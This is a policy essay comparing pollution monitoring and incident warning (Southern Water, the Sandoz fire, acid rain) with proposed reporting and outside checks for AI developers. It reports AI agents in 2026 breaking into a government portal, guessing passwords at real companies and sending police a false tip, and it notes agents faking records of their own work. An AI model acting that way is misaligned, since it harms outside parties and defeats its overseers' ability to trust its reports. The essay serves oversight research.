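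Southern Water showed how easy it was to cheat. In 2019 the financial regulator, Ofwat, found that staff had arranged for some treatment works to release no treated sewage when a sample was due, sometimes by taking the sewage away in tankers. With nothing to sample, the works could not fail the test, and staff did not have to invent any figures. In 2021 a court fined the company £90 million for 6,971 illegal discharges between 2010 and 2015.

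Most English sewers carry rainwater and sewage together. In heavy rain, storm overflows release the mixture into rivers so that it doesn't back up into homes. Permits allow this in exceptional conditions, but for years nobody knew how often it happened. Water companies had monitors on only 862 overflows in 2016. By the end of 2023, monitors covered virtually all of the roughly 14,500 overflows, and that year they recorded 464,056 spills lasting a total of 3.6 million hours.

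The monitors record only when an overflow starts and stops, not how much comes out or what is in it. Under the counting rule, a ten-minute spill and a 12-hour spill each count as one. Even so, once the monitors were in place, companies could no longer say that overflows were rare.

Volunteers found probable spills that the monitors missed. Peter Hammond, a retired professor of machine learning who lives near the River Windrush in Oxfordshire, obtained years of flow records that water companies held for two sewage works. He and his colleagues trained software to recognise the pattern that a spill leaves in the flow, and in 2021 they reported 926 probable spills that nobody had disclosed. Later that year, several companies admitted that some works might be treating less sewage than their permits required, and regulators then opened an investigation covering more than 2,000 works. In 2025 Ofwat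 fined Thames Water £104.5 million over its handling of wastewater.

Other volunteers go to the river itself. Collins, France and colleagues (2023), in *The potential for freshwater citizen science to engage and empower*, describe several schemes run by the Rivers Trusts, the British and Irish charities they work for. Under one, anglers and others count the mayflies, stoneflies and caddisflies in a sample from the riverbed. These insects are sensitive to pollution, so if the count falls below a trigger level, the organisers tell the regulator, which looks for the cause. In another scheme, volunteers walk the banks in dry weather and photograph pipes that should carry only rainwater. Dirty water from such a pipe often means a plumber has connected a washing machine or toilet to the wrong drain. In south-east London and nearby areas, follow-up visits by Thames Water helped homeowners correct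 more than 400 misconnected appliances.

A single day's test gives only a snapshot, since pollution varies with the river's flow. One trust issues a scorecard for a stretch of water only after 12 samples in a year. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers often ignore volunteers' results.

The Independent Water Commission, chaired by Jon Cunliffe, made 88 recommendations in July 2025. It proposed that a single body replace Ofwat and take over the water functions of several other regulators. It recommended keeping self-monitoring but making it harder to manipulate, through more automatic measurement, public data, outside checks and inspections. The government used stronger language, promising to end self-monitoring in favour of what it called "open monitoring".

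A white paper in January 2026 set out the new regulator's powers, including inspections without notice. Creating the regulator requires an act of Parliament and a long transition, so in 2026 water companies were still doing much of the sampling. Since January 2025, companies have had to publish the start of each storm overflow discharge within an hour, so swimmers know to stay out of the water. The Environment Agency planned 10,000 inspections of water company sites in the year to March 2026, about twice as many as the year before.

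### Outside checks on AI developers

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a routine discharge is the misbehaviour it expects from models in testing. Most of it does no harm outside the company, and developers could eliminate it only by stopping the tests. A law could require them to report each month how many hours unreleased agents had internet access, how many outside systems the agents contacted and how often a safeguard blocked them. Regulators don't know what level is safe, but they could start with the level the best-run companies already achieve, as American water regulators do.

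Such a report would be worth little without outside checks, and the English experience suggests several kinds.

An automatic monitor could record every connection that leaves a test environment. A cloud provider or another third party should run it so that the developer can't switch it off or edit the results. Like the monitors on storm overflows, it would provide limited information. It would reveal little about what an agent was trying to do, but it would show that a supposedly sealed environment was online. The machines that Irregular ran for Anthropic's tests had this fault, which is much like a washing machine wrongly connected to a drain meant for rainwater.

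Website owners and volunteer researchers such as Transluce's can look for stray agents on the internet, much as anglers check rivers for a drop in mayflies. Their monitoring would be more useful with an agreed trigger level for reporting and someone to report to. If several universities saw automated password-guessing on the same weekend, for example, a public body could ask each large developer to search its logs. Volunteers would still miss some incidents, such as an agent inventing data inside a company, because these leave no trace on anyone else's website.

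Outsiders need the raw records for that, as Hammond did. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have some of this access. A developer could also give researchers a random sample of transcripts, with private information removed, to search for incidents its own staff had missed.

An AI company's records may be less trustworthy than a sewage company's, because the AI agents being monitored might falsify them. Agents have already faked records of their own work. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. That is a good reason to keep at least one set of logs where the agents can't reach them.

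A regulator could judge self-monitoring by the share of incidents that a company reports before anyone else does, a measure the Environment Agency already applies to water companies. Outsiders caught some of the 2026 incidents first, including the Hugging Face breach, though Anthropic found the false police tip itself. If outsiders kept finding incidents first, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the monthly reports. A high share of self-reported incidents would be weaker evidence that the reports were reliable, because it could also mean that outsiders weren't looking.

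### The Sandoz fire

Shortly after midnight on 1 November 1986, a warehouse owned by the chemical company Sandoz caught fire just outside Basel, Switzerland. It held about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, many of them pesticides. The water used to fight the fire washed roughly 10 to 30 tonnes of the chemicals into the Rhine, along with a dye that turned the river red. The poison killed eels for about 400 kilometres downstream, and waterworks in West Germany and the Netherlands had to stop drawing from the river.

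A 1976 treaty already required any Rhine government that knew of a serious accident to immediately inform the countries it might affect. French and West German officials complained that official warnings reached them late, by some accounts a day or more after the fire. The people of Basel had sirens, but a town downstream had to rely on officials in another country to remember to warn it while they were dealing with their own emergency.

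The fire also made people look more carefully at the river. They learned that Ciba-Geigy, another Basel company, had spilled about 400 litres of weedkiller the day before the fire, and they discovered other companies' spills in the following weeks. Similarly, in July 2026, one developer's disclosure prompted another to go back through its logs.

The International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine now runs a Warning and Alarm Plan through a chain of alert centres from Switzerland to the Netherlands. The centre nearest to an accident sends a report to the centres downstream, and each of them tells the authorities and waterworks on its own stretch. There are three kinds of message:

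- A warning means that the pollution could seriously harm the river or the drinking water taken from it.
- An information message covers smaller events that exceed a guide value or are likely to attract public attention.
- A search report goes out when a monitoring station finds pollution that nobody has explained, and asks the centres upstream to look for the source.

The guide values depend on the substance. For many organic chemicals they are a few micrograms per litre, or roughly one or two teaspoons in an Olympic swimming pool. The centres are supposed to pass on warnings at once, without waiting to learn who was at fault. A computer model estimates when the pollution will reach each place and how diluted it will be.

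The Dutch border is about 700 kilometres downstream from Basel, so water moving at one metre a second takes about eight days to reach it. A warning that arrives a day late still leaves a Dutch waterworks a week to prepare, but it may be useless to a village just below Basel.

The plan does not depend entirely on companies' honesty, because stations along the river also test the water. According to the environmental chemist Juliane Hollender and colleagues, in 2014 the station at Weil am Rhein, just below Basel, detected ten major spills, totalling more than 25 tonnes, of chemicals that earlier testing would have missed. Warnings don't keep poison out of a river, so after the fire chemical companies also built basins to catch the water that firefighters use.

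### Three late warnings in 2026

AI has no equivalent of the Rhine's alert centres, and in three of the best-known cases of 2026 the people affected learned about the event long after it happened.

| | Australian Medicare portal | Three companies in a Gemini test | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | May | 18 July |
| Developer knew | By 12 August | Late July | Late September |
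| Those affected learned | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | Google gave no date | 7 October |

The Medicare case began when OpenAI asked an experimental model, which lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products, how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia.

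OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, at an address meant for tips from the public, 29 days later at 2.42 am. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

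Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to establish more facts before it spoke to those affected, and that it had learned it was better to share partial information early. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

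The September email was inaccurate despite the extra four weeks. It said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement, quoted at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to change its passwords. Meanwhile, the portal may have remained open to anyone else who found the same weakness.

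In *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), OpenAI acknowledged incidents involving several Australian government websites and wrote, "We are sorry and working to do better in the future." It said that it had tightened network restrictions and monitoring. It has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

In the second case, Google's Gemini took part in a hacking exercise run by Irregular, the firm that also ran Anthropic's tests. The target was a fictional company, but a real one had the same name, and the test machines were online by mistake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords for one system and found login details for two others in a public repository. Irregular says it notified the developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September, after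 The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

Google says it made sure the three companies were told, and that the model stopped once it identified them as real and did no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google did not announce the episode publicly because it considered it "mistaken identity" and not misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which cites press reports.

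That distinction is a poor test for deciding whom to warn, though it may matter to researchers. A company whose password a model can guess needs a new one, whatever the model believed. Other companies could also have learned from the case, since anyone can leave login details in a public repository.

An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites reports that the tip came in on 18 July and did not seem to divert police resources. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the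 tip, long enough for detectives to have questioned someone over it. Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip.

### Three clocks

Hoefer observes that the Philadelphia case involves at least three clocks. To compare these cases, it helps to measure the time from the event until the developer detects it, the time from detection until a regulator learns of it, and the time from detection until the people affected learn of it.

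The first delay was the longest in Philadelphia and probably in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had emailed Services Australia on 12 August, the agency would still have waited 54 days instead of 83. Legal deadlines that start at discovery can't shorten the time before discovery. A law could instead require developers to check the logs of any test with internet access within, say, a week, just as a water permit sets a schedule for sampling. Checking late is also expensive. OpenAI told Australians it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old data for incidents, and it has notified more than 100 organisations.

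The statutes have concentrated on reports to a regulator. Australia had no AI regulator for OpenAI to tell in August, and its other offices were not well prepared. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Prime Minister's department, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. But it also found that the government's own procedures were designed for malicious attacks and did not suit an incident like this one.

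The third clock matters most to the people affected, and the state laws on AI incidents set no deadline for it. The owner of a hacked server first needs to know which machine the agent entered, when, how it got in and whom to call, and can wait for an explanation of the model's behaviour. OpenAI could probably have sent those first details in August.

A warning plan for AI could copy several features of the Rhine's. Each country would have a contact point staffed at all hours to receive urgent warnings. A developer would have to send a warning whenever its agent entered or altered someone else's system without permission, whatever the reason, and correct the details later. If a website owner found traces of an agent it couldn't identify, the contact point could also send out a search report, and every large developer would have to check whether the agent was its own.

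Early warnings will sometimes be wrong. A waterworks with full reservoirs can close its intake for a day with little disruption, but an agency that takes a public service offline over a false alarm inconveniences everyone who uses it. In the first message, the developer could state how confident it is and let the system's owner decide what to do. Sending every warning through a government office is also risky, because the office may care about the publicity. The Australian documents show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Developers should therefore warn the owner directly and tell the contact point at the same time.

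Australia may be the first country to try something like this. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with time limits, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome a mandatory scheme. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator on 10 November, with compulsory reporting of security breaches and independent checks of frontier models. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

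## Acid rain and harm without an incident

The Sandoz fire happened on a particular night, and somebody could have telephoned the towns downstream at once. Acid rain had no comparable event to report, because power stations caused it through their normal work. They burned coal, which contains sulfur, and released sulfur dioxide every day. In the air the gas turned into sulfuric acid, which fell with the rain. The acid that slowly killed the fish in a lake came from more than one source.

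An incident reporting system would have received no reports of any of this. Scientists found the problem by measuring rain, and governments reduced it by measuring and limiting chimney emissions.

### Acid in the rain

The measurements that revealed acid rain began in 1947, when the Swedish scientist Hans Egnér set up a network of stations to find out how much the rain fertilised crops. It grew into a European network in 1954, and in 1961 another Swede, Svante Odén, started one for lakes and rivers. Odén used these records to show that rain and surface water had become much more acidic over about a decade (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019, *Acid rain and air pollution*). He announced this in an October 1967 newspaper article about "chemical warfare" among the nations of Europe.

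Others had discovered much of this earlier. The chemist Robert Angus Smith studied the rain around Manchester in 1852 and later coined the term "acid rain". Eville Gorham worked out most of the causes between 1955 and 1963, but the work met with what Gorham called a "thundering silence". Odén got attention partly by being provocative, but also had years of comparable figures from many places that showed a change over time.

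In the United States, Gene Likens and colleagues collected their first rain samples in 1963 at Hubbard Brook, a forest in New Hampshire. Cary Institute's *Acid Rain* gives their average pH as about 4.1, against about 5.2 for natural rain. Each one-point drop in pH means ten times as much acid, so this rain was roughly 13 times as acidic as natural rain. "It was a big puzzle," Likens said in CBS News' *What happened to acid rain?*. Samples from around the Finger Lakes in New York state then gave similar results, which suggested that the cause wasn't local. Researchers eventually traced air masses backwards and linked the acid to sulfur dioxide released hundreds or thousands of kilometres away.

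An earlier attempt to clean up the air had made acid rain worse. In the 1970s, American power companies built more than 400 tall chimneys to meet limits on sulfur dioxide in the air near their plants. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) point out in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that the chimneys improved the local air by sending the gas high enough to come down elsewhere as acid. Anyone who checked only the monitors near the plants would have thought the policy was working.

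### A treaty that began with measurement

When Sweden raised acid rain at the OECD, most delegates thought sulfur dioxide was a local problem and tall chimneys would solve it. The Swedish delegate Göran Persson changed their minds by reminding them that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents.

Eleven countries then measured their emissions, air and rain, and used weather models to estimate how much of each country's sulfur landed on each of the others. People called the resulting tables "blame matrices". In 1977 the project concluded that every European country's air was measurably affected by its neighbours. A permanent monitoring network, EMEP, started the same year because countries needed to compare their data, according to the United Nations commission that hosts it (UNECE, 2019).

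In November 1979, governments on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and signed the *Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1983). The convention defines this as pollution from so far away that nobody can generally tell one source's contribution from another's. Its promise to cut emissions was weak, because countries agreed only to "endeavour to limit" pollution and gradually reduce it. The articles on information were much more specific. Countries would exchange emissions figures, starting with sulfur dioxide, use comparable methods where possible, and keep their models open to review.

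According to a footnote, the convention contains no rule on liability for damage. That may have made the rest of the convention easier to agree on, because a government that expected to pay for fish killed in Norway would have had a strong reason to dispute the measurements.

In 1985, a group of countries agreed to cut sulfur emissions by at least 30% between 1980 and 1993. From 1988, negotiators worked instead from "critical loads", estimates of how much acid a particular lake or forest can take before it suffers significant harm. European emissions of sulfur dioxide have fallen by 80% or more from their peak. The treaty doesn't account for all of this decline, since substantial cuts in Eastern Europe came only when the communist governments fell and much of the region's industry collapsed.

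### Ten years of argument in Washington

The United States studied acid rain for a decade before limiting it. In 1980 Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to research the problem. NAPAP's annual budget grew from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987, according to National Academies figures. Its first assessment was due in 1985 but was delayed by two years, Congress's audit office reported (GAO 1987).

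The summary of the assessment, published in September 1987, concluded that acid rain had damaged only a small fraction of American lakes and streams and that the damage was unlikely to get much worse. This strongly supported the Reagan administration's opposition to expensive new controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Report on Acid Rain Hotly Disputed*. Environmental groups called the summary propaganda but did not criticise the three volumes of research it was meant to summarise. Canada's environment minister said the conclusions were out of step with current research, according to *NAPAP releases interim assessment*.

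Something similar had happened to an earlier panel, which the White House had asked to review joint work with Canada. LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt*, a guide to a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, recounts that the panel found acid rain serious and recommended cutting emissions. In a separate appendix, Fred Singer, the only member the White House had chosen directly, doubted that there was enough data to justify action.

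The sceptics were right about some things. German warnings in the 1980s that acid rain was killing Europe's forests were often exaggerated, as Grennfelt's group acknowledges, and a large Norwegian study that confirmed the damage to fish found no significant evidence of damage to forests. After ten years and $537 million, NAPAP concluded in its final draft that acid rain was a long-term problem that needed controls, but was not a crisis. People on both sides welcomed the draft, according to the Bangor Daily News article *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster*.

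Research had narrowed the dispute over acid rain but had not settled how much to cut emissions. Congress and the first President Bush, who had made a campaign promise about acid rain, decided that in 1990. Schmalensee and Stavins explain that nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of different levels of cuts, so the government picked a target just short of the point where further cuts were expected to get much more expensive.

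### A cap, a market and a meter

The programme that Congress created in 1990 worked in five steps:

1. Congress set a cap. The aim was to bring yearly sulfur dioxide emissions 10 million tons below their 1980 level. From 1995 the programme covered the 263 dirtiest coal-fired generating units, and from 2000 about 3,200 units, which together could emit 8.95 million tons a year.
2. The government gave power companies allowances, mostly free. Each one permits a plant to emit one ton, in a given year or later.
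3. Companies could buy, sell or save allowances.
4. Meters in the chimneys ran continuously. A plant's emissions are the concentration of sulfur dioxide in the gas multiplied by the flow of gas. If a meter fails, the rules fill the gap with an estimate that is usually too high, so the owner has a reason to repair it.
5. At the end of the year, officials compared each plant's emissions with its allowances. A plant that was short paid an automatic fine of $2,000 a ton and also gave up future allowances to make up the excess.

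The fine rises with inflation and was about $5,050 a ton for 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025).

Trading made the cuts cheaper. Suppose plant A can remove a ton of sulfur dioxide for $150 and plant B for $600, and an allowance to emit one ton costs $300. A removes 1,000 tons more than it has to and sells the spare allowances to B. A makes $150,000, B saves $300,000, and total emissions are the same as if B had made the cut.

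Nobody had to prove that a plant's sulfur had killed a particular fish, or that its operators had been careless. The regulator also didn't need to offer a waiver to companies that confessed, because it already knew from the meter what they emitted. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the chance of detection was close to one. Complying was also cheap, since an allowance sold for $273 at the government's 2004 auction, far less than the fine, and compliance was nearly 100%.

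### What brought emissions down

| Year | Sulfur dioxide from American power plants (million tons) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 15.9 |
| 2004 | 10.2 |
| 2010 | 5.1 |
| 2022 | 0.85 |
| 2024 | 0.60 |
| 2025 | 0.71 |

The figures up to 2010 come from Schmalensee and Stavins, and the one for 2022 comes from EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024). The last two figures come from Reilly's *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (2026) and cover coal-fired plants, which emit nearly all of the industry's sulfur dioxide.

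Between 1990 and 2004, power plants burned more coal and generated 25% more electricity from it, but their sulfur dioxide emissions fell by 36%. The early improvement therefore didn't come from using less power.

Some of the early cuts in emissions came from changes to the railways, however. Congress freed rail companies to set their own prices in 1976 and 1980, and the cost of moving coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half. This coal contains little sulfur. Emissions at plants in the programme were already falling from 1985 to 1993, before the programme took effect. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early cuts to the railways and two-thirds to the programme. A rule that made every plant install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the exhaust gas, might have kept some companies from switching to the cheaper coal.

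Trading contributed much less to the cuts after 2010. A federal court struck down a later set of trading rules in 2008, and the replacement rules allowed little trading between states. Allowances that had cost more than $1,200 in 2005 sold for 56 cents in 2012. Most of the later cuts came from stricter rules for individual plants and states, cheap natural gas and the closure of old coal plants. In 2025 emissions rose by 18% as the government promoted coal and rolled back pollution rules. The meters recorded the rise promptly, but measurement doesn't ensure that limits are enforced when the government no longer wants them.

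The programme's main benefit was to human health, which hardly anybody expected. The government had measured and limited sulfur dioxide to reduce acid rain, and lakes and soils recovered more slowly than scientists had hoped. But sulfur dioxide also forms fine particles, and during the 1990s evidence mounted that these kill people. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits, over 95% of them to human health, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. The law didn't let the EPA tighten the cap in response to the new evidence, which is a good reason to build regular reviews into any limit on a harm that people don't yet understand.

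### Which AI harms have this shape

*Cognitive Pollution Revisited*, an essay from April 2026, observes that leaded petrol lowered the intelligence of a generation of children even though no single tank caused a measurable injury. A few possible harms from AI look similar.

Small biases in ranking are the clearest case of harm without an incident. In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Bogen contrasts software that openly rejects a job applicant with software that consistently ranks certain applicants a little lower. Suppose the second kind cuts one group's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. Out of a million applicants from that group, 10,000 lose an interview they would have had, and another 900,000 would not have had one anyway. Only about one in 91 of the applicants without an interview missed out because of the software, and none of them can tell whether they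 did.

Emotional dependence on chatbots is harder to measure. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress such as psychosis or mania. This estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because people who are already ill also use chatbots, and some may find them helpful. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model could seriously distort a user's beliefs or take over decisions the user should make. It found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

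The information available to the public can also get worse without any single incident. A Russian network of more than 280 websites published propaganda that AI developers' software could collect as training data. When the rating company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, they repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. A single false answer does little harm, and the person who reads it may never learn that it was false.

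### Tolerances instead of incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) asks whether reporting rules would catch harms that occur without a distinct incident. It proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-backed hacking campaign. They worked less well for psychological harm from chatbots and for sexualised images of real people that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour.

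In both cases, a single conversation or image fell below the threshold. The cases met the criteria only because one criterion lets assessors group incidents with a common cause. Even then, neither case reached "severe" in any single category on the existing scales, so the verdict seems to have depended partly on judgment. California's law has no rule for grouping and counts deaths and injuries from "a single incident".

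Gomez and colleagues call a continuing, low-level harm to a large population a "standing condition". It differs from a hazard because the harm is already happening. A rule that triggers when harm has occurred will either trigger every day, until people ignore it, or never trigger.

Banks have a similar problem with fraud, because some customers lose money to it every day. They compare their losses with the usual level and raise an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England also makes financial firms decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose doing this for AI in three steps. Developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories overlap but differ. Developers would then measure these harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally,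 regulators would set tolerances, and developers would report any spike, sustained rise or crossed threshold.

Small samples produce more false alarms than large ones. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's users normally show signs of dependence, and the developer must report if the measured share reaches 0.15%. If the developer checks 5,000 randomly chosen users a week, it will find five cases on average, but about one week in eight, chance alone will produce the eight or more cases that require a report. If it checks 100,000, it will find about 100 cases on average, and chance will almost never push the count to 150.

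The baseline is the weak point of the scheme. If a product is harmful from launch, the harm will be part of the baseline, and a rule that flags unusual changes will not detect it. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers hold most of the data and would choose their own baselines unless someone else set them. So a regulator needs an absolute limit as well as a limit on change, and figures from before the product existed if anyone has them. Odén could compare his measurements with rain records from the 1950s. For chatbots, researchers would need data on how lonely or confused people were before they started using one.

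### Low doses and who decides

Setting an absolute limit means deciding how much exposure is too much, and regulators of chemicals have argued about that for decades. Until the late 1960s, American officials dealt mostly with poisoning that showed up within days or weeks. Then laboratories learned to detect tiny traces of chemicals, and studies began to link low doses to cancer. Bogen recounts that federal agencies reached very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions.

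The disagreement is usually about what happens at doses too low to study directly. For example, suppose a study finds that people who talk to a companion chatbot for four hours a day have an extra 2% chance of becoming seriously isolated. If the risk is proportional to time, 15 minutes a day carries an extra risk of 0.125%, or 12,500 extra cases among 10 million light users. But the study is equally consistent with an hour a day being harmless, in which case there would be no extra cases among them.

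In a 1983 report known as the Red Book, the National Academy of Sciences proposed organising such arguments by separating risk assessment (estimating how large a harm is and how certain that estimate is) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). Many agencies gave the two jobs to different staff. Bogen thinks AI needs the same separation, because a developer now often chooses the tests, interprets them and decides whether to release the model. An outsider can't easily tell whether the choice of test determined the answer in advance.

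The NAPAP dispute shows what goes wrong otherwise. Critics accepted the research but thought officials had written the summary to suit a policy. In May 2025, the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. Bogen objects that the order cited no new evidence and came with a plan to build many more reactors.

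The separation can't be complete, because somebody has to choose between the 12,500 and the zero, and that choice depends partly on how cautious they want to be. Bogen also quotes the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who feared that refining the estimates further and further would become a permanent excuse for delay. Still, it helps if scientists publish both numbers and a named official has to say which one the policy relies on.

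### Faster evidence

American acid rain research took ten years, long enough for a chatbot to go through dozens of versions. Orben and Matias (2025) argue in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* that research on technology is caught in a cycle. Companies spend too little on studying harm, and independent scientists lack the money and data to do it instead, so the evidence arrives late. Governments struggle to regulate without that evidence, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research.

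The existing evidence often conflicts. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, note that observational studies of social media users often find worrying links, while randomised trials tend to find small, mixed or no effects. One possible reason is that a trial which takes a few teenagers off an app for a month can't show what would happen if their whole school stopped using it.

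Orben and Matias propose several ways to speed things up, according to a University of Cambridge summary. The public would report harms to a registry, much as people already report polluted streams. Researchers would test possible remedies while still investigating the harm. Panels of scientists or affected people would decide how much evidence justifies such a test, and would require less if the company had obstructed research.

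They also want a public list of suspected harms, ranked by concern and modelled on lists of hazardous chemicals. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, which Matias's work inspired, describes how a suspicion would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. Reports from the public matter because apps treat each user differently, so a laboratory test or a general survey can easily miss a problem that affects a small group.

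These proposals risk false alarms. In 1985, dying forests would probably have been near the top of a "bad if true" list, and fine particles would not have been on it. A company could also lose customers over a suspicion that proved wrong. But a low standard of evidence is much easier to defend for trying out a remedy than for banning a product. Having a chatbot suggest a break after two hours costs its maker little, and the trial would show whether the breaks helped.

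### What sulfur has that AI lacks

Sulfur dioxide is a single substance with well-understood chemistry, so a ton from one chimney is equivalent to a ton from another. AI harm has no agreed unit. According to Montag and Elhai (2026), in *The jingle jangle fallacy in digital well-being research is hindering scientific progress*, researchers on technology and mental health still use the same word for different things and different words for the same thing. A market in allowances would make even less sense than a single measure of harm, since a teenager who can't stop talking to one chatbot is not helped when users of a rival chatbot become less attached to it.

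Unlike exposure to acid rain, chatbot use is often a choice, which further complicates research and regulation. A widower, for example, may talk to a chatbot every evening because he likes it and has nobody else to talk to. A researcher who finds that heavy users are lonely has to work out whether the chatbot made them lonely or loneliness led them to the chatbot. And if adults know the risk and carry on, some people will think the government has no business limiting their use.

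Measuring and limiting what a chatbot does can also interfere with free expression, as Bogen acknowledges. Measuring users' dependence on a chatbot would require reading private conversations, which is more intrusive than measuring the gas in a chimney. A cap on misinformation would require someone to rule on what is false, and a government could use that power against its critics. It is safer to limit features that don't depend on anyone's opinions, such as messages that make users feel guilty for leaving.

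Acid rain also had no agreed measure of harm until people built one, which is the best reply to the complaint about units. People could always weigh sulfur, but they couldn't work out from the weight how much a lake could tolerate. Experts first discussed such limits, called critical loads, in 1982, and many scientists were sceptical. Later they found simple chemical stand-ins for the damage, such as how much acid a lake's water can still neutralise, and countries mapped them using a common method. The idea became the basis for a treaty in 1994, 27 years after Odén's article. Governments had already agreed on the crude 30% cut in 1985, without waiting for this measure.

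AI products change much faster than coal does, so no one will ever have 27 years of readings on one chatbot. A survey could instead follow the same few thousand volunteers for decades, whichever models they use, and ask how lonely they are, whom they confide in and what they believe about some checkable facts. Egnér's stations likewise measured the rain regardless of what kind of boiler the sulfur had come from. The survey couldn't show on its own that AI had caused a change. Researchers would also need developers' records of use, just as the OECD project needed figures for emissions as well as for rain.
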